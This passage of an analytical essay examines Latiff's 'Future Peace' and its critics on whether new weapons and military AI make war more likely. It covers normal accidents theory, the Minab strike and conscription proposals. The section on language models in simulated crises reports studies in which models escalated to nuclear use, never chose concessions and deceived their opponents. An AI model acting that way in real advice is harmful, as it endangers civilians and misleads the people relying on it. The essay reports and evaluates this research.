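Bratton thought this was an excellent case for normal accidents theory and that Latiff should have used it. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory to explain disasters in risky technologies. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied it to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*, finding near misses in episodes such as the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held a few weeks after Petrov's false alarm.

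The theory depends on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that its parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot recognise. Tight coupling means that events follow one another quickly and the system cannot tolerate delay. For example, a software update might change how a radar labels aircraft. A threat-assessment program then reads the new label as hostile, and a planning program recommends putting the fleet on alert. The enemy detects the alert and raises its own, even though no part of the system has broken. If each step takes a day, somebody will probably notice the label, but if each takes seconds, people may not notice a problem until the enemy goes on alert.

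This would strengthen Latiff's case, because an accident of this kind requires neither aggressive policy nor biased data. It could also happen with expert systems, so his concession to Reichberg doesn't weaken the argument. The theory also suggests building in delays and cutting some of the connections, however good the algorithms are. Latiff agreed that Sagan's work was "very pertinent", but in his reply he discussed only Sagan's view that the spread of weapons makes conflict more likely, not complexity or coupling.

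A weakness of the theory is that it is hard to refute, because it treats accidents in such systems as inevitable but doesn't predict when they will happen. The Cold War also ended without an accidental nuclear war. Sagan's near misses suggest that luck played a part, but in each one people or procedures stopped the trouble.

### Language models in simulated crises

In his 2019 talk, Latiff could only predict what an AI adviser would recommend. Researchers have since studied escalation by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries and recording the models' choices. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends this method to legal and moral harm.

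The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The closest they came was returning to the starting position, in about 7% of choices. These results support Latiff's remark about empathetic and counterintuitive solutions better than any evidence available in 2019. However, the models also deceived their opponents and often predicted their moves well, which takes a kind of subtlety.

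GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Latiff worried that speed would leave people no time to question advice, whereas in these games the advice itself became more dangerous as defeat approached. The simulation also sometimes replaced a player's move with a more violent one without telling the opponent that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such a replacement.

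The set-up encouraged aggression. The countries were fictional, every game had a winner, and some players were told that their opportunity might not come again. The games also had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive.

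Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much calmer behavior. They asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

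Part of the gap arises because a long game gives each side many chances to cross the line, and one crossing is enough to count. The tasks also differ, since Jensen's team asked for one recommendation, while Payne's models had to win against an opponent who responded. If this difference in tasks explains much of the gap, a model that gives moderate advice on a single question could still take part in an escalating exchange. The other side's reaction would then be the most important step in Latiff's argument, and tests of one answer at a time would miss it.

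Jensen and colleagues also found the kind of surprise that Latiff said commanders dislike. When they asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. But the questions were multiple choice and left out sensible responses such as asking for more information or consulting an ally. No human experts answered them, so the study doesn't show how consistent people would have been.

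Neither experiment directly tests whether aggressive policy makes a model's advice more aggressive. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on records from a belligerent military and another on records from a restrained one. In the benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. These results suggest that what a model has learned about a country's policy can affect its advice, which fits Latiff's prediction, but that a restrained policy can affect it too.

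### Maven and the school at Minab

The Maven Smart System, the best-known American decision-support system, combines data from many sources and uses machine learning to help find targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in an Army trial, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people in 2003. US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools could cut work that takes hours or days to seconds, but that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

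On the first day of the war, American missiles struck a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. At least 123 children died, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all.

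The cause of the strike is not officially settled. Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That article's headline goes further than the findings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

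The Pentagon began an investigation in March, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that a related intelligence review had been slow to start. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the findings would not be published until after the midterm elections. Newsweek reported on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished.

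If Bloomberg's account is right, Minab illustrates the danger of bad data that Latiff described in the talk, and perhaps also the danger of hurried decisions that he described in *Future Peace*. The data were out of date rather than planted by an enemy. Minab is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because people make the same mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers put their intended target in the wrong place on a map. Minab also provides little evidence about escalation, since the war had already started and nobody has shown that software influenced the decision to begin it.

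Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision at Minab. He may well be right, but that person may not have had enough time or information to reject the target. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Reichberg had made a similar point two years earlier, when he urged that arms-control talks cover software that only recommends targets as well as autonomous weapons.

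Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An automated check could catch an outdated image that a hurried analyst misses. But it adds another part to a complex system, and Sagan warned that safety measures can cause accidents in this way. The risk is greater if commanders use the time they save to strike more targets instead of examining each one longer.

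## The debate over Future Peace: do new weapons make war more likely?

*Future Peace* is mostly about how wars start. Latiff took up that subject in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, on a Notre Dame panel about new weapons with Scott Sagan and two other scholars. The Notre Dame International Security Center's *Seminar Series* quotes him calling advanced weapons "so seductive that they invite their own use". He complained that the United States was spending heavily on hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, although nobody had worked out how they fit into strategy. That spring he also told the University of Notre Dame, for its article on the book, that the attack on Ukraine showed how big arsenals and high-tech weapons "embolden autocrats".

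Building a weapon can make its use more likely without making war more likely. In his *Existenz* essay, Latiff cites a 1964 interview with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Asked whether anyone had seriously discussed not using the bomb, Oppenheimer replied that "the decision was implicit in the project". But the United States had been fighting for more than three years when it used the bomb in August 1945, so the example shows at most that a new weapon can change how a country fights. In the University of Notre Dame Press's *The Fight for More Ethical Technology in “Future Peace”*, published in February 2022, Latiff said he had a broader aim for the book, which was to make people notice the part technology plays in leaders' motives for using force.

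Four critics took up that idea a year later. The Karl Jaspers Society of North America, a philosophical society, lists the session on the book among its 2023 meetings. It was to be held online on 24 and 25 March, together with a session on AI in warfare, according to the society's *Call for Papers 2025*, a page that also keeps older announcements. Each critic was to have half an hour, including Latiff's reply and a discussion. The society also planned to post an edited video, but no video has been found. The essays in *Existenz* are therefore the best record, though they are not transcripts.

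### Weapons, costs and confidence

Latiff and his critics argued about three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that technology causes wars. The second is that leaders start wars more readily when fighting is cheaper and safer for their own side. The third, which Latiff cares about most, is that leaders' faith in new weapons influences their decisions.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a leader values victory at 100 and expects losses of 60 from a war, whether or not the country wins. The leader multiplies 100 by the estimated chance of winning, then subtracts 60.

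| Situation | Believed chance of winning | Expected cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 60 | Loss of 10 |
| More faith in the same weapons | 0.7 | 60 | Gain of 10 |
| Cheaper war | 0.5 | 40 | Gain of 10 |

In the second row the weapons have not changed. If the real chance of winning is still 0.5, the leader has chosen a war that will bring an average net loss of 10. In the last row the leader may be judging the odds correctly, but the war brings smaller losses. In every row the reason for fighting is the 100, which might stand for territory, security or revenge. Technology would cause a war in the strict sense only if a weapon supplied that reason.

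The illustration leaves out the enemy, who might offer something to avoid a fight. Even at 0.7, the leader should prefer any settlement worth more than 10. So confidence need not lead to war, but it means the enemy has to offer more to prevent one.

### Lucas: wars have political causes

George Lucas, a military ethicist at the US Naval Academy, argues in *From Future War to Future Peace* (2022) that Latiff has not shown that technology makes wars more frequent. He calls the claim "barely a plausible induction" from the evidence in Latiff's two books. In his view, wars have political or economic origins and break out when adversaries cannot or will not settle. Technology affects how destructive a war is and perhaps who wins it. He thinks people who blame the weapons are confusing the character of war with its cause and frequency. He notes that the telescope helped the Venetian navy fight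 but didn't produce more naval wars.

Lucas's main modern example is nuclear deterrence. Many people credit the threat of mutual destruction with preventing a third world war, although he adds that it pushed conflict into proxy wars and insurgencies. The United States then built smaller, tactical nuclear weapons because it wanted weapons it could use. Nobody has used them in combat, and he thinks they caused no war that would not have happened anyway.

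Lucas's other example is precision-guided weapons. He says that designers began making smaller, more accurate weapons in the 1970s, which reduced deaths among soldiers and civilians. American forces used them to great effect in the Gulf War of 1991, but that war began because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. He challenges anyone to name a war that a country fought because it had drones or precision weapons, and says there are none.

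Lucas is right that Latiff has no such case. But demanding one is too strict a test, because a war can have a political cause and still depend on what the leader expects it to cost. If cheaper weapons tipped only one close decision in ten toward war, every resulting war would still have a political explanation, and nobody could tell which ones would not have happened without the weapons.

Nuclear deterrence also works against Lucas's argument. If hydrogen bombs made large wars rarer by making them ruinous, weapons do affect how often countries fight, and a weapon that makes war less ruinous might make it more common. Lucas partly concedes this when he writes that innovation has in some respects reduced the frequency of larger wars.

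Latiff's answer on nuclear weapons is also weak because it is inconsistent with his earlier argument. He calls them a special case that nobody should compare with less existential technologies, but a few pages earlier he used Oppenheimer's bomb as evidence that leaders who invest in superweapons intend to use them.

Latiff's argument about precision weapons is stronger. He accepts that they reduce civilian casualties, but argues that accuracy has nothing to do with preventing a war and that heavier use may cancel out the benefit. He cites a forecast that world spending on them will grow by almost 6% a year from 2022 to 2030. Rising spending doesn't show that accuracy tempts leaders to fight, since countries also buy more weapons when they feel threatened. Latiff himself says the question is unresolved.

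### Reichberg's request for evidence

Reichberg found Latiff's reasoning intuitively plausible. Setting aside the danger of accidental war, he asked for empirical evidence for the argument that leaders fight more often when few of their own soldiers are at risk, or at least a serious look at the opposing case.

He made part of that case himself, drawing on a 2018 article by Nathan Leys on autonomous weapons in international crises. Leys points out that a leader who does nothing after a soldier's death may suffer severe political damage, but destroyed machines "do not have grieving families". If an autonomous weapon strays across a border, both governments can also excuse the incident as a malfunction. Stealth bombers and remotely piloted drones already let the United States strike with little danger to its own people, so autonomy may not add much temptation. Reichberg notes that Leys also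 considers the arguments on the other side.

A real crisis followed this pattern in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Restraint would have been much harder if the aircraft had carried a crew.

Leys's argument, though, is about what happens after an incident, while Latiff's is about whether leaders send the aircraft at all. Both could be right. If drones tripled the number of dangerous incidents and halved the chance that each led to war, the overall risk would still rise by about half. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested how incidents escalate. He had national security professionals respond to simulated crises involving either drones or crewed aircraft,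 and concluded that drones can limit escalation. That supports Leys, but it does not show how often leaders would send drones on missions they would never give a pilot. Lin-Greenberg noted that earlier scholarship had mostly expected drones to make leaders quicker to act.

Scholars are also studying how AI influences the decision to go to war. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) examines more mundane and immediate possibilities than a machine that escapes human control.

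Reichberg added a danger that he thought Latiff had not expressly mentioned, the security dilemma. One country sees a rival's forces growing, fears that the rival will soon have a decisive advantage, and attacks first. The attacker believes the rival's weapons are effective and may expect heavy losses of its own. AI could make this worse if countries believe that fighting at machine speed gives a decisive advantage. The security dilemma seems a better reason to worry about war between great powers than the argument about risk-free war, since any such war would bring heavy losses.

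### What Latiff gave up and what he kept

Latiff told Lucas that he "could not agree more" about the political causes of war. He was not sure he had ever said explicitly that technology causes more wars, and if he had, he had sent the wrong message. He believes that unquestioning faith in new weapons contributes to leaders' decisions to fight, but he admitted that this is hard to prove.

This is a real retreat, but smaller than it sounds. *Future Peace* warns that new technologies may increase the chances of war, which is a claim about how often wars happen, even if it isn't one about what causes them. In the same essay, Latiff told another critic that "the cheaper conflict becomes, the more likely it becomes". If he holds to that, he still disagrees with Lucas wherever a new weapon makes fighting cheaper.

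Latiff gives Vladimir Putin as an example of misplaced faith. He writes that in the months before the invasion of Ukraine, Putin gleefully announced a series of super-missiles that would supposedly make Russia unstoppable. Putin had also said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Latiff argues that if Putin believed what he was saying, that belief may have influenced his decision to invade.

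Putin may not have believed his own boasts, since a leader who wants to frighten NATO will boast either way. The dates are also weak evidence, because Putin made the remark about AI in September 2017 and unveiled most of the missiles in March 2018, almost four years before the invasion, though he was still praising a new hypersonic missile in late 2021. Most of these weapons were meant to threaten the United States and its allies, and they were of little use for capturing Kyiv. They could have emboldened Putin by persuading him that NATO would not send troops, but NATO sent none, so that confidence would have been justified. Russia's worst mistake was to expect a quick victory over Ukraine, which could have come from poor intelligence or contempt for the Ukrainians as easily as from faith in technology. Records of what Putin's advisers told him about the weapons would help to settle the matter,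 but without them the example shows only that Latiff's explanation is possible.

Latiff also suggests that Israel's trust in its technology gave it a false sense of invulnerability before the Hamas attack of October 2023. That may be true, but it would explain why Israel was unprepared, not why anyone chose to start a war.

Bratton offers Latiff better support, quoting the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's finding that "underestimates of the price of war are a common companion" to decisions to go to war. He also recalls that in the 1990s, American enthusiasts promised that sensors and precision weapons would allow quick wars with few casualties, and critics warned that politicians would believe them. The 2003 invasion of Iraq would have been a better example for Latiff than Putin, since American leaders sent a fairly small, high-technology force and expected a short war. Even then,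 historians would have to separate the leaders' trust in their weapons from their wishful thinking about Iraqi politics.

Bratton is not wholly persuaded. In twenty years of teaching officers, he has rarely heard one say that future conflicts would be easy. Latiff could answer that he is more worried about civilian leaders, whom he calls technologically illiterate. If both are right, the remedy may be to make politicians listen more to military officers.

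### A public that does not pay

Lucas and Latiff agree almost completely about the American public. Latiff says that people have become "fairly blasé" about conflicts, partly because the fighting is far away and the government deliberately keeps many deployments quiet. He also blames poor civics teaching. He thinks Congress doesn't restrain the president because the public is uninterested, and that when something then frightens people, they demand action with too little thought. His example is Iraq, which posed no credible threat to the United States. Lucas puts much of the blame on the combination of the all-volunteer force that replaced the draft and the new weapons that later sharply reduced casualties, which left most families with no one at risk.

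Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, explains the result in economic terms. When the price of something falls, people want more of it. American wars have cost trillions of dollars, but Jenkins (2022) argues in *Cheap War and What It Will Do* that they are cheap in the sense that the government borrows the money, which leaves later taxpayers with the bill, and about 1% of society bears the physical danger. Politicians therefore risk little by going to war. In the illustration above, the country would still bear the full 60, but the leader who decides might feel only 40 of it.

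Latiff's remedy is conscription, which *Future Peace* calls perhaps the simplest solution if the country is going to keep fighting endless wars. He would require everyone to serve, with no exceptions, so that questions of war and peace become impossible to ignore. He thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will do this unless someone attacks it directly, but he wants a public discussion.

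Jenkins proposed a compromise in which everyone of military age would vote on whether to go to war. War would require a majority, and only those who voted yes could be drafted to fight it. The vote resembles the Ludlow Amendment, a constitutional change that members of Congress considered several times between 1935 and 1940, and the draft rule comes from Robert Heinlein's novels. Jenkins argues that the scheme would make wars harder to start and would share the danger among those who had in effect volunteered.

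Jenkins acknowledges that voters would not have the secret intelligence that might justify a war. A person can also coherently believe that a war is just and not want to fight in it, and under this scheme they could dodge the draft by voting no. Jenkins grants that these are "hardly the conditions for a fair election". He replies that it isn't obviously unjust to ask supporters of a policy that requires sacrifice to make that sacrifice first, and that a clearly just war would still win enough votes.

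The proposal also has practical problems. The government would need a record of who had voted yes, so the ballot could not be secret. Congress has not declared war since 1942, so a rule that covered only declared wars would not have stopped the wars in Vietnam or Iraq.

Latiff did not think the scheme was any more workable than a simple draft, and he objected that it would excuse everyone who voted no. He wants opponents of a war to have something at stake too, because people who are safe can stop paying attention. He wrote that fairness was not the point.

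The evidence that conscription prevents wars is poor. Latiff says that the burden of the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan eventually became too great for the American and Soviet invaders. But both countries sent conscripts and fought for years before leaving, so a draft may help to end a war that it did not prevent. Latiff could reply that his draft would be stricter, since many better-off young Americans avoided Vietnam through deferments. But in the same essay he quotes an 1870 petition from forty Catholic prelates as evidence that arms build-ups lead to war, and the petition complained partly about "huge standing and conscript armies". A large conscript force may make the public more careful about war, but it also gives a leader more soldiers to send.

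Automation is another problem for his remedy. A draft gives people more to lose personally from war only if conscripts are in danger. If machines do most of the fighting, as Latiff expects, many conscripts might spend their service maintaining drones far from the enemy.

Jenkins and Bratton both asked whether all the factors in the book matter equally. Latiff answered that they were all important, or he would not have mentioned them. He did say that arms control would be easier to achieve because it needs only political will, while better education or conscription would probably take generations. A government still couldn't tell from this where to begin. If public indifference matters more than faith in weapons, for example, stricter testing of AI would do little to prevent deliberate wars.

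### Would American restraint be enough?

Bratton's last objection was that the book is mostly about the United States. He asked what Americans would achieve by improving civics teaching, loosening the government's ties to the arms industry and limiting military AI if other powers did not do the same. He also wanted to know whether Russian and Chinese leaders are optimistic about future wars, because their decisions matter too.

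Reichberg, writing from Norway, saw the fascination with superweapons as distinctively American. He cited a survey by Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which most Americans accepted using a nuclear bomb against a non-nuclear enemy if it would protect American troops. But that result may have less to do with a love of technology than with how highly Americans value their own soldiers' lives.

Latiff conceded that it would be unrealistic to expect American reforms alone to make the world peaceful. But he thinks the United States will remain a leading power whose example other countries follow, including when it arms. *Future Peace* gives the example of China and Russia, which watched American forces win easily in 1991 and 2003, decided that nobody would dominate them in that way, and modernised their militaries.

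Rivals would not necessarily copy American restraint. To do so, they would have to trust that the United States meant it, whereas they can copy its weapons to protect themselves without that trust. Such restraint is hard to imagine from Russia, which Latiff himself says seems willing to use any weapon without regard to morality. He finds China more restrained, though it is arming quickly, so his hope of leading by example is more plausible there, especially if each side can check what the other does.

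Latiff could have given the stronger answer that some wars begin mainly because of decisions in Washington, and that the United States could avoid those wars whatever its rivals did. The invasion of Iraq, which first made him doubt his own service, was one of them.
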